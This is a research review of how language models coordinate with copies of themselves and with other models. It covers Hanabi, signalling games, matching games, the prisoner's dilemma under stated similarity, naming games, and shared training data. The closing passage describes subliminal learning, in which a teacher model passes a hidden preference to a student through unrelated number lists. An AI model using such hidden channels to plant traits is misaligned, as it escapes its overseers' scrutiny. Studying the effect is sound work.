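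In the full game of Hanabi, mixed teams may do better than this example suggests. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed one Grok 3 Mini agent with o4-mini agents. Teams of Grok 3 Mini alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. This evidence is preliminary and covers only two models. Hayler and colleagues also point out that, unlike earlier Hanabi research, this study does not score a game as zero when the team loses all its lives, which makes misunderstandings look less harmful.

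### A shared text of principles

Developers who cannot foresee every game might still agree on general advice for their agents. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text of this kind, called a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to the prompts. Under this definition, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It should check whether another equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two symmetric players could swap roles.

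In Cat & Dog, this advice was enough for text agents. In the second set of games, all sixteen pairings of the four models, both mixed pairs and pairs of copies, removed the wall and scored 5 in every game. Examples of successful play from three other games helped less, raising the average score of mixed pairs from 2.9 to 4.8, and several pairings still failed.

The next table shows how often text agents failed when playing with copies, before and after the researchers added the principles.

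| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, before | Grok 4.1 Fast, after | GPT-5.2, before | GPT-5.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Grok benefited more than GPT-5.2, and both sometimes became too cautious. In Brittle Bridge, agents waited for each other to step onto the bridge, so Grok's failure rate doubled, but its average score improved from about −150 to −16 because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse. In the ten-round signalling games, agents took the safe fallback every time instead of building a convention that would have scored higher. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on a convention that the partner may not share.

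Programs gained less from the principles. In Cat & Dog, the average score rose from −0.51 to 4.46 for programs by different models, and from 2.41 to 4.55 for two programs by the same model. The score of a program paired with itself fell from 9.75 to 5.50, so a developer who tested only self-play would have concluded that the principles did harm. The principles also led programs to choose the higher-scoring lever over the one with the red arrow, but elsewhere they did not eliminate the difference between self-play and cross-play.

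In the two games where different models already shared a convention, the advice made their programs less compatible. Their average score fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed and from 0.93 to 0.73 in the Matrix Game. A rule against arbitrary conventions applies equally to one that nearly everyone follows and one that only the agent itself follows. The Matrix Game also has no safe fallback, so every good choice is arbitrary. Off-belief learning has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues note that their method can settle on either option when two players move at once and score only if they match.

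The researchers also had GPT-5.4 generate and revise principles automatically, keeping those that worked best for programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several ways the partner might plausibly interpret them, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. When Grok played as a text agent, this text helped it more than the handwritten one did. It also brought modest gains when programs by different models were paired, but it did not make two programs by the same model more compatible. Neither text improved the text agents' scores in simplified Hanabi.

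## Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Under Hayler and colleagues' principles, an agent avoids arbitrary conventions because an unfamiliar partner may follow different ones. An agent that knows its partner runs the same model seems to have less reason to avoid them, because it can infer that its copy will find the same conventions natural. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning, which assumes that both players think alike, superrationality.

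Telling a model that its partner is a copy can raise agreement only if it makes the model's choice more consistent from run to run. Suppose a model answers 50 in 60% of runs and 100 in 40%, so that two copies match 52% of the time. If being told about the copy led the model to choose 50 in every run, the copies would always match. But the model can't see its answers from other runs. In a run where it leans towards 100, it will conclude that its copy does too, and choose 100. If it reasons this way in every run, the match rate stays at 52%.

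Two identical programs that receive the same input and contain no randomness will make the same choice, so they can match on any number, such as 17, without a focal point. Language models usually involve randomness, so two copies that treat every number as equally good may well choose different ones.

When the players have different roles, the model's choice must also be consistent across roles. The sender of a signal has to predict that its copy will read the signal as the sender itself would if it were the receiver, and that prediction can be wrong.

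### What the information adds in matching games

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports how thirteen models played one-round games after the researchers told them that their counterparts ran the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were hosted models from large developers. The other eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two-player games had two to ten actions, and the researchers rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. They ran about 53,000 tests, including some games between teams.

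The score compares the players' joint payoff with that of the worst Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Zero means that the copies equalled that payoff, +1 means the best possible joint outcome and −1 the worst. In one of the paper's examples, two players earn 3 and 2 points if both choose A, while the equilibrium in which they randomise gives them 1.2 each on average, so the benchmark is 2.4 points. A pair that settles on A earns 5 points in total, the most possible, and scores +1, while a pair that fails to match earns nothing and scores −1.

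In a plain matching game with ten equally good options, random choices match 10% of the time. With that rate as the benchmark, a score of 0.5 means that the copies match 55% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in the matching games. Two of the open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, came close to the hosted models. Scores changed little on average across the two-player games as the number of actions grew. Larger groups did much worse. When four to six copies played in two teams with three actions each, most of the models tested scored below the Nash benchmark. The researchers left the two hosted models out of these games because of the cost.

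These scores don't show how much telling a model about its partner affected its choices, because the experiment has no condition that hides the partner's identity. A model that chooses one of ten options 80% of the time matches its copy at least 64% of the time and scores at least 0.6, whether or not it has thought about its partner. The experiment also has no pairs of different models, which might have scored just as well if they favoured the same options.

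Ballestero and colleagues repeated their matching task with prompts that described the partner as an identical copy or as another person, instead of just "another LLM". Copies matched 1.7 percentage points more often when told their partner was a copy, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true effect could be zero and is unlikely to be much above five points. Describing the partner as a person changed the match rate by 0.9 points, which was also not significant.

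This effect is small compared with the 19-point gap between copies and different models on the same task. Copies matched more often mainly because they had the same weights, and knowing that their partner was a copy added little. But models that were told spent less of their written reasoning on what a partner would probably think of, and more on finding one option that stood out as a meeting point. Perhaps both lines of thought usually led to the same answer.

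### Why it made signalling worse

The same information made results worse in Cat & Dog, the game in which Alice can signal an animal with a lamp or give up points for a safe outcome by removing the wall. Hayler and colleagues told the model in the prompt that its partner was "an identical instance of yourself" and that only their assigned roles differed. They expected a model with a consistent idea of the natural signal to then use it and earn the full 10 points.

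Before the change, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, it removed the wall in about 5% and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall more than 95% of the time before the change and about half the time after it. When playing Bob, these models also guessed from the light more often instead of bailing out. If Bob always guesses, GPT-5.2's new behaviour earns about 0.25 points per game, compared with 5 for removing the wall every time.

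The models had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false assumption. A copy does share a model's conventions, but these models had no consistent convention to share. A short calculation shows how much consistency the game requires. Let a be the probability that Alice turns the light on for a cat minus the probability that she does so for a dog. Let b be the probability that Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on minus the probability that he does so when it is off. If both animals are equally likely, Bob is right with probability:

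½ + ½ab

If Alice always turns the light on, a = 0 and Bob is right half the time however he reads the light. Signalling is better than removing the wall only if Bob is right more than 75% of the time, which means ab must be greater than ½. If a and b are equal, each must be above 0.71. If they have opposite signs, because the model turns the light on to mean "cat" but reads a lit light as "dog", copies do worse than random guessing.

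Plain matching is much less risky than Cat & Dog. Both copies answer the same question, so their match rate is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of choosing option i. This rate can't fall below chance, and even a weak preference raises it. Matching games also have no safe action, so a model that overestimates its own consistency loses nothing, whereas in Cat & Dog it gives up a guaranteed 5 points.

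The two sets of results are therefore compatible. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* shows that copies often do well when they are told their partner is a copy and only have to match. Hayler and colleagues show that the same information can make copies do worse when one has to interpret the other. A model that uses the same convention in both roles, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Cat & Dog, could still benefit from knowing that its partner is a copy.

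### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

In matching games, both players have the same interests, so knowing that the partner is a copy can only help a player predict the partner's choice. In other games, it may also affect whether the player is willing to cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates two explanations for cooperation among duplicates. Similar agents may find it easier to predict what the others will do, or they may see their interests as aligned.

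Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of situation in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, mainly with the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, which is not true in a pure coordination game.

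The researchers told each model that its decision-making was X% similar to the other agent's, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They explained that the percentage described how the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent saw the same figure. An earlier prompt had said only that the player was "X% similar to your opponent", and models had interpreted it in at least three ways.

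Nine models played, with ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. Their responses to the similarity figure differed greatly:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
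- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and not at all above that.
- GPT-4o varied its choice at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

Many models treated the figure as the probability s that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then yields 2s points on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 50%. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 points, the threshold in this calculation fell to 20%, and several models began to cooperate at much lower similarity.

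This calculation is controversial because the player's choice does not cause the partner's. Evidential decision theory lets a player count its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do, while causal decision theory does not. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini sometimes used causal reasoning even at 100% similarity. Their argument was that defection is better for each player, that the partner would reach the same conclusion, and that both would therefore defect. The belief that a copy reasons the same way can thus support either cooperation or defection, depending on the decision theory applied.

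The models' written reasoning suggests that prediction explains their cooperation better than loyalty does. Another model classified the reasoning texts. By its classification, nearly all the models mentioned maximising their own points, while concern for the joint total was mostly absent. Arguments from the symmetry between the players became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of texts. However, the prompt instructed the models to maximise their own points, which would discourage them from expressing concern for a copy.

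Kundu and colleagues also tested whether models can judge how similar they are to others. Five models from four developers answered questions from four tests, on moral choices, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge. Each model then read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own, and rated how similar the two were. The ratings were high throughout, and so were most of the similarity scores the researchers calculated directly from the answers. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models' answers to it differed a great deal, but they still rated one another as similar.

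These ratings affected play. The models averaged 1.62 points with their own ratings, but when the researchers gave them similarity scores calculated from their exam answers, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02. Gemini and Claude also cooperated more when a high score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded such scores.

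The study measures willingness to cooperate, so it doesn't show whether models from different developers would match on an arbitrary choice. The high ratings still suggest a risk. Two models may agree about moral dilemmas and explain themselves similarly, yet one may use "on means cat" and the other "on means dog". If each mistakes their general resemblance for a shared convention, they may signal when they should take the safe action. GPT-5.2 made that mistake even with an identical partner.

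### When the partners must do different things

Being alike is a disadvantage when one player has to act and the other has to hold back. Hayler and colleagues' Narrow Tunnel game was inspired by a video of two Waymo cars, each trying to yield to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who will usually go if a car gives way, but two identical cars both end up waiting.

Telling each car that the other is run by a copy of the same model does not settle which one should go. If one concludes that it should go because the other will wait, the other concludes the same. If each independently goes with probability q, the chance that exactly one goes is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half, reached when q is one half. Two different models can succeed every time if one always goes and the other always waits, although two copies of the first would block each other and two copies of the second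 would never move.

The agreement gap explains why. It gives copies an advantage in symmetric matching games and an equal disadvantage when the game rewards different choices.

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 9% for different models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, about as often as when they were supposed to match.

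The models knew enough valid answers to differ more often. Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, which reduced agreement between copies from 27% to 12%. These random choices matched the same model's answers to the ordinary prompt, which asked it to differ, only 4% of the time. So giving copies different instructions can prevent much of their agreement. Telling the models that they faced a copy reduced agreement by an average of only 2 percentage points, which was not significant, but the reduction was significant for models that do not reason before answering.

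In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently. When there are two equally good ways to differ, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differed only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. The paper's explanation is that copies with the same information tend to make the same choice and have nothing to break the tie.

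That can't be true of every model, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same games. When every pair of different choices earns the same score, two copies that choose independently from the same distribution can't do better than random choice, so the GPT copies must have used something that distinguished them. The most likely cue is their position in the game, since the researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2.

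Players who follow the same rule can also choose different actions when they want to match. In the battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different meeting place, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, so its copies must usually have chosen different places, probably because each picked the one it preferred.

Kundu and colleagues found a similar problem in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The models usually swerved, but Gemma 4 31B always went straight when told that the other player was 0% similar to it. Some of the reasoning behind such choices was that a completely different player would not take the same action. Both players receive the same similarity figure, so if both reason this way, they crash and lose 10 points each.

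Copies can divide roles if they can see a difference between their positions and respond to it consistently. In the tunnel game, text agents knew which end they had started from and could watch each other move. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.58 points, close to the −5 that the quickest pairs of programs scored. Copies of GPT-5.2 also nearly always got through, but they took about three more turns and averaged −8.92.

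## Mixed teams that can learn from earlier rounds

Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast got through the tunnel partly because each could watch the other move. Most of the other experiments so far ended after a single answer or signal, and in many of them different models did worse together than copies did. Agents that share a codebase or a road may interact many times, so a mismatch in the first round may matter little if they correct it in the second.

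A short calculation shows how much repetition is worth in Cat & Dog, where a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and removing the wall earns a safe 5. Suppose the sender always uses the same signals, and the receiver switches to the opposite reading after one mistake. If m is the chance that the first reading is right, n rounds of signalling earn on average:

10n − 20(1 − m)

Removing the wall every time earns 5n, so signalling is better when n is greater than 4(1 − m). For a single round, this gives the earlier condition that m must exceed 75%. If the first reading is no better than a coin toss, signalling breaks even over two rounds and does better over three or more. In ten rounds, a pair that starts with opposite conventions still earns 80 points, compared with 50 for removing the wall every time. But only one of them may switch conventions, because if the sender changes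 its signals at the same moment as the receiver changes its reading, they misunderstand each other again.

### Ten rounds of signalling

Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round game of this kind. The sender knows whether the blue or the red lever is correct and can show the receiver a square or a circle. The receiver learns afterwards which lever was correct. Text agents played 50 games with copies of themselves. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and finished below the safe total of 50 in 4% of games. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points and finished below 50 in 16% of games. In the single-round game, copies of Grok had failed more than half the time.

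Copies can therefore form a convention as they play. It is still unknown whether text agents running different models can do the same, because the researchers paired text agents only with copies in these games. In this game and two others, the researchers did test mixed pairs of code agents, which write a whole program before the game starts.

In the version with scrambled signals, the sender presses one of two buttons, and a hidden rule that stays the same for the whole game decides which button shows the square. The sender never sees the signal, and the receiver never sees which button was pressed. In the lever game, both players choose one of five equally good levers in each round and score 1 point if they match. Each player sees the levers numbered in a different random order, so "lever 1" is usually a different lever for each player.

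The table gives average scores for five models' programs. The percentages are the share of games that had a total below 50 in the signalling games, or no matches in the lever game.

| Ten-round game | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct signals | 96.3 (0%) | 76.2 (13%) | 25.5 (39%) |
| Scrambled signals | 73.4 (9%) | 54.8 (32%) | 51.2 (28%) |
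| Five levers | 4.6 (38%) | 6.1 (10%) | 5.5 (12%) |

With direct signals, programs by different models scored only half the safe total. The averages in the last two columns are rough, with standard errors of about 14 points, but a difference of 51 points is hard to attribute to chance. The programs had nine opportunities to correct a misunderstanding, but many had no instructions for doing so. One program by Grok 4.1 Fast paired the signals with the levers in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. One by Gemini 3 Pro put both lists in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. Neither rule used earlier results. If these two programs played each other, they would misread all ten signals and score −100.

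DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program with another convention. Its sender reveals the correct lever in the first round. After that, a square means "the same lever as last time" and a circle means "the other one". The program uses the history of the game, but only a partner with the same rule can follow it.

Scrambling the signals doubled the score of mixed pairs, even though it makes the game harder. When a hidden rule connects buttons to signals, a program can't reliably use a fixed interpretation, so it has to learn from earlier rounds to do well. Pairs of programs written by one model lost their initial advantage, and their score fell almost to that of mixed pairs. Both kinds of pair scored close to what they would have earned by playing safe.

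The mixed pairs still failed in more than a quarter of these games, partly because their programs learned in different ways. Gemini's sender signals the correct lever from the start, while its receiver sits out the first round for half a point and then works out what the signal meant. Grok's sender presses the buttons in a fixed order for the first two rounds, whichever lever is correct, so that the receiver can see which signal belongs to which button. When paired with Grok's sender, Gemini's receiver will treat those test presses as real messages.

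### Matching on a lever with no name

The lever game is the closest of the three to a pure coordination game. Because the numbering differs between players, no lever can be a focal point, and copies start with the same one-in-five chance of matching as anyone else. If both players follow the simple rule of choosing at random until they match and then repeating that choice, the chance that they have matched by round t is 1 − 0.8ᵗ, which gives an expected 6.4 points over ten rounds. Two programs by one model averaged 6.1 points, and programs by different models averaged 5.5. Scores vary so much from model to model that this difference means little.

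A pair can do better if, after the first round, one player stays on its lever and the other switches to it. They then match in the first round with probability one fifth and in all nine later rounds, for an average of 9.2 matches. This requires the two players to act differently, which identical players may not do.

Claude Opus 4.5 said one of its programs starts with lever 1, moves to the partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays. If two players using this rule don't match in the first round, each sees the other on a lever numbered above 1. Both move, which only swaps their positions. Each then sees the other on lever 1, a lower number, so both stay where they are for the rest of the game. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 points when paired with themselves, about what this rule would produce. Two Claude programs written on separate occasions averaged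 9.2, presumably because they differed in who moves and who stays.

### The naming game

Larger groups can also settle on a shared choice by interacting repeatedly. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents name the same object each round and remember what others called it. Flint Ashery and colleagues showed in 2025 that populations of copies of one language model form conventions in this way. When the names are meaningless, the one that becomes the convention depends on chance.

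Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed different models in one population. A standard trial had 24 agents and three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja", "hdsad" and "vokhg", and went as follows:

1. Each of three models runs eight agents and gets its own label. Every agent has a memory with room for 20 labels, and at the start all 20 are its model's own.
2. The experimenters draw a speaker and a listener at random.
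3. The speaker's prompt shows its memory and the three labels in random order, and the speaker names one of them.
4. The listener adds this label to its memory and drops the oldest one. The speaker's memory stays the same.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the population agrees on one label, or until 1,440 interactions have passed, in which case the trial counts as unresolved.

According to the prompt, both players were choosing a label for the same thing in repeated interactions. The prompt contained no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing.

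At the start, two agents of the same model would nearly always give the same label and two agents of different models almost never would, so the agreement gap is close to its maximum of 1. Once the population agrees on a label, the gap is close to 0. Most of these trials end in agreement, including 323 of 324 in three families of models with public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5).

Those populations mixed a large, a medium and a small model from one family, which this report calls siblings. In all seven families that Minegishi and colleagues tested, the population adopted the strongest model's label most often and the weakest model's label least often. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of trials. With two models and two labels, Claude Opus 5's label won over Claude Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 trials, and GPT-5's won over GPT-5 mini's in 32 of 48.

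A further experiment mixed model families, combining Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B, which are similar in size. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so no model clearly dominated. Practically every population must have reached agreement, because these shares add up to 100% and an unresolved trial would have counted as a loss for all three models. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so the experiment tested models from only two developers.

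We don't yet know how quickly mixed families agree compared with a single model. Minegishi and colleagues give no times for mixed populations. Their single-model populations began with empty memories, whereas the mixed ones had to overwrite 20 copies of a rival label, so comparing their times directly would have been unfair. Within families, the number of interactions needed rose 14- to 19-fold when the population grew eightfold, from 3 agents to 24, so each agent had to speak about twice as many times.

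### Why populations agree without trying

The explanation that Minegishi and colleagues propose rests on how strongly a model favours whatever label is most common in its memory. If label k fills a share mₖ of the memory, the model says it with probability:

mₖ [1 + w (mₖ − Σ mⱼ²)]

Assertion strength, w, differs between models. When w is zero, an agent says each label in proportion to how often it remembers hearing it, and the population has no steady pull towards agreement. When w is positive, common labels become more common. Suppose one of two labels fills 60% of an agent's memory. An agent with w = 0 says that label 60% of the time, the smallest Gemma 4 model (w = 2.52) says it 72% of the time, and the largest (w = 3.44) says it 77% of the time. The larger model's agents keep their label longer, so others hear it more often and adopt it.

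In the three families with public weights, w rose with model size and predicted the order of winners in every case. But the researchers estimated w from the same trials whose outcomes it was meant to explain, so this checks the account's consistency and is not an independent prediction. For the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, their method could not distinguish the large models from the medium ones.

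On this account, models don't need to share an idea of which label is natural, as long as they share a tendency to repeat the label they have heard most. This is encouraging for mixed populations, although agreement takes many interactions and the naming game makes it easier by having no penalty for a mismatch. Agents also hear every label exactly as the speaker said it, so they don't have to work out what a signal means, as receivers do in the signalling games.

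### A weaker partner or a different convention

In the naming game, the score depends only on whether the agents match. In harder tasks, a mixed team can do worse than a team of copies just because one member is less capable. Suppose two copies of model A score 0.9 on a task, two copies of model B score 0.4, and A and B together score 0.6. The two models' conventions may be compatible, and B's mistakes may explain the whole 0.3 drop from A's score. Or B's mistakes may lower the score only to 0.7, and misunderstandings between the models may explain the other 0.1. The three scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

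The clearest test is to pair models that score equally well with their own copies. If they score much lower together, a weaker partner can't be the reason. Hu and colleagues found this in Hanabi, where agents trained by the same method scored about 24 with themselves and 2.5 with each other. When the models differ in skill, the weaker model's score with its own copy is a useful benchmark. Replacing one weak player with a stronger one should not lower that score, so a lower score suggests that the partners misinterpret each other.

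By that standard, the mixed Hanabi teams in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* show no sign of conflicting conventions, since they scored between the levels the two models reached in unmixed teams. Each mixed team had one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents. In teams of five, the Grok agent raised the score by about 1.7 points. That is more than the 0.7 points expected if every agent contributed equally and the usual 3.6-point difference between the models held for teams of five.

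Hayler and colleagues give two reasons why such scores may hide misunderstandings. One is that the study's best results relied on software that worked out for the agents what each hint implied. This applies less to the mixed teams, whose agents made these deductions themselves and kept notes from turn to turn. But all of them had the same instructions and note format, which agents from separate developers would probably not share.

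The other objection is that the scoring rule lets a team keep its points after losing all its lives. A team that misreads a hint late in the game may then lose very few points, so conflicting conventions would barely lower its average score.

### Equally skilled partners in a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* includes a few pairs of models from different developers with nearly equal scores. Each agent has a map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two have to agree on every move. They can write whatever they like to each other for up to 50 turns, so they have plenty of chances to clear up a misunderstanding. A score of 1 means they reached the goal, and 0.5 means they got halfway there.

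Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. The table shows how it did with four models from other developers.

| Partner | Partner with its own copy | Mixed pair, partner writes first | Mixed pair, GPT-4.1 mini writes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

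In the last two rows, the mixed pairs scored between the two models' own scores, so GPT-4.1 mini's weakness may explain the whole loss. It can't explain the loss in the first two rows, where the two models were about equally good. The mixed pair with Flash-Lite averaged 0.30 over both orders, compared with 0.375 for copies, a difference only slightly larger than the margin of error. The mixed pair with Grok 3 averaged 0.29, compared with 0.40 for copies, and the entire difference came from mazes in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote first.

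The first message can set the convention for everything that follows. Two copies of Grok 3 failed in one maze because one gave the row before the column and the other read the column first. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) look the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the problem. Overall, though, copies disagreed less often than other pairs, with 40% lower odds of a disagreement after allowing for the models' strength and developer. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of what they had said.

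Models from the same developer seem to work together better than models from different developers. In fifteen pairings of different models from the same developer (Google, OpenAI or xAI), mixed teams scored on average 0.03 higher than the mean of the two models' scores with their own copies. In eight pairings of a Google or xAI model with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, they scored on average 0.06 lower than that mean. This is only weak evidence that models from one developer share ways of communicating, because the same-developer pairs included more of the strongest models, which may be better at compensating for a weak partner.

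Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. When paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1, it scored higher than either model in the pair did with its own copy, although the differences were within the margin of error. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. At other times they split up and explored the maze separately, which the grading program could not track, so their score understates how well they did.

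## What shared training data supplies and what each developer adds

On many tasks, models from different developers match far more often than chance, and copies of one model match even more often. Match rates alone don't show that shared training data causes the first result or that what each developer adds causes the second, because several causes can produce the same rate.

### Four parts of a match rate

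Suppose players who choose at random match with probability c. Let X be the average cross-agreement in a group of models and S their average self-agreement. The following four terms always add up to 1:

c + (X − c) + (S − X) + (1 − S) = 1

The table shows this split, in percentage points, for the twelve open questions from Ballestero and colleagues. The question about months has 12 possible answers, and the one about letters has 26. If the other ten have about 100 each, random choices would match about 2% of the time.

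| Instruction | Chance (c) | Common to different models (X − c) | Particular to one model (S − X) | Scatter within a model (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something | 2 | 35 | 21 | 42 |
| Match your partner | 2 | 51 | 19 | 28 |
| Differ from your partner | 2 | 7 | 18 | 73 |

The rate of matching by chance depends only on the number of options, but a researcher can easily underestimate it by counting options that players never consider. Players who choose at random among the ten best-known cities will match 10% of the time. A researcher who assumed they were choosing among 100 cities would expect a rate of 1% and attribute most of the matches to a common preference.

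The part of the agreement that different models share is evidence that they lean towards the same options, whatever the reason. The part found only among copies of one model is evidence of stable differences between models, which could come from their training text, post-training, network design or chance events during training.

Copies of one model can make different choices because each picks its words partly at random, and a prompt can change how often they differ without retraining. In the matching pennies experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?*, copies that reasoned before choosing agreed in at least 83% of pairs in the Row role, except for Gemini in one game. When they could also consult a randomiser, the rate fell to about half for three of the models.

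Scatter can also hide a common preference, since a model that varies its answers can't match anyone reliably. The following ratio corrects for this:

(X − c) / (S − c)

This measure is 100% if different models match as often as copies do, and 0% if they match only as often as they would by chance. For the three rows of the table, it is about 63%, 73% and 28%. The reward for matching therefore brought the models' preferences closer together, although it hardly changed the agreement gap.

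*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) makes a similar comparison for whole texts. A score near 1 means that answers from different models are about as similar to each other as answers from one model. The score was 0.905 for overall meaning but only 0.341 for exact wording, measured by shared strings of words. Agents that need to choose the same file name or password must match on wording, and there models from different developers are much less similar to each other than answers from one model are.

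### Why different models might match

In some puzzles, the structure alone singles out an answer, which Aharon and colleagues describe in terms of symmetry. If a puzzle looks the same after two options swap places, a player has no structural reason to prefer either. An option that stays in place under every such swap stands out. Reversing the numbers from 1 to 9 swaps 1 with 9 and 2 with 8 but leaves 5 where it was, so two reasoners who had never read the same text could both settle on 5. Reversing the numbers from 1 to 100 leaves nothing in place, because 50 swaps with 51, so a match on 50 or on 1 needs some other explanation.

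The 0.9 lever in the game by Hu and colleagues is like the number 5 here. Agents can find it without having read anything, so when they match on it, that isn't evidence about their training text.

Models can also match because they tend to choose by position. Apart from the preference for the first option, Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B favoured central options on the Nottingham questions, while people drew on a wider range of cues. Such habits can't explain the 35 points that different models had in common on the open questions, because those questions didn't list any options.

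Even where training text causes models to make matching choices, they need not have trained on the same text. Two models trained on separate halves of the web would both learn that people say heads before tails. Lupu and colleagues' two hint-giving programs, one based on web pages and the other on news articles, came close to this situation and still interpreted each other's hints correctly when the hints were close associations. Models may therefore need only text from a common culture, which would make their compatibility more robust than if it depended on developers downloading the same files.

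Matches on odd, specific strings are better evidence of shared training text. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered "Dwarf shortage" when asked for the shortest joke. Symmetry, list position and well-known facts don't explain this match. The joke was presumably in both models' training data, though one model's data could have included it in text that another model wrote.

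Developers often train models on the output of other models, so this practice is a serious rival to the shared-data hypothesis as an explanation for matching choices. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied its effect with a classifier, a program trained to recognise which model wrote a text. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

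These accuracies limit how much the two models' distributions can overlap, and Yuan and colleagues showed that this overlap is an upper bound on the match rate. If the two sources are equally common, the best possible classifier is right with probability 1 − overlap/2. An accuracy of 96.5% therefore means an overlap of at most 7%, while 59.8% allows up to 80%. The true overlap may be lower, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

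Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of such borrowing among released models. They trained the classifier on text from five models, then had it assign text from a sixth to one of the five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and usually attributed Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too. It attributed 76% of DeepSeek's responses to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text. Because the classifier had to pick one of the five, these results show only which of them each model resembled most. Grok may write like ChatGPT because it was trained on ChatGPT's text, or because both companies wanted the same kind of assistant.

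Models can even pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. For example, a teacher model instructed to love wolves writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers then names wolves as its favourite animal more often. They did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different pretrained models.

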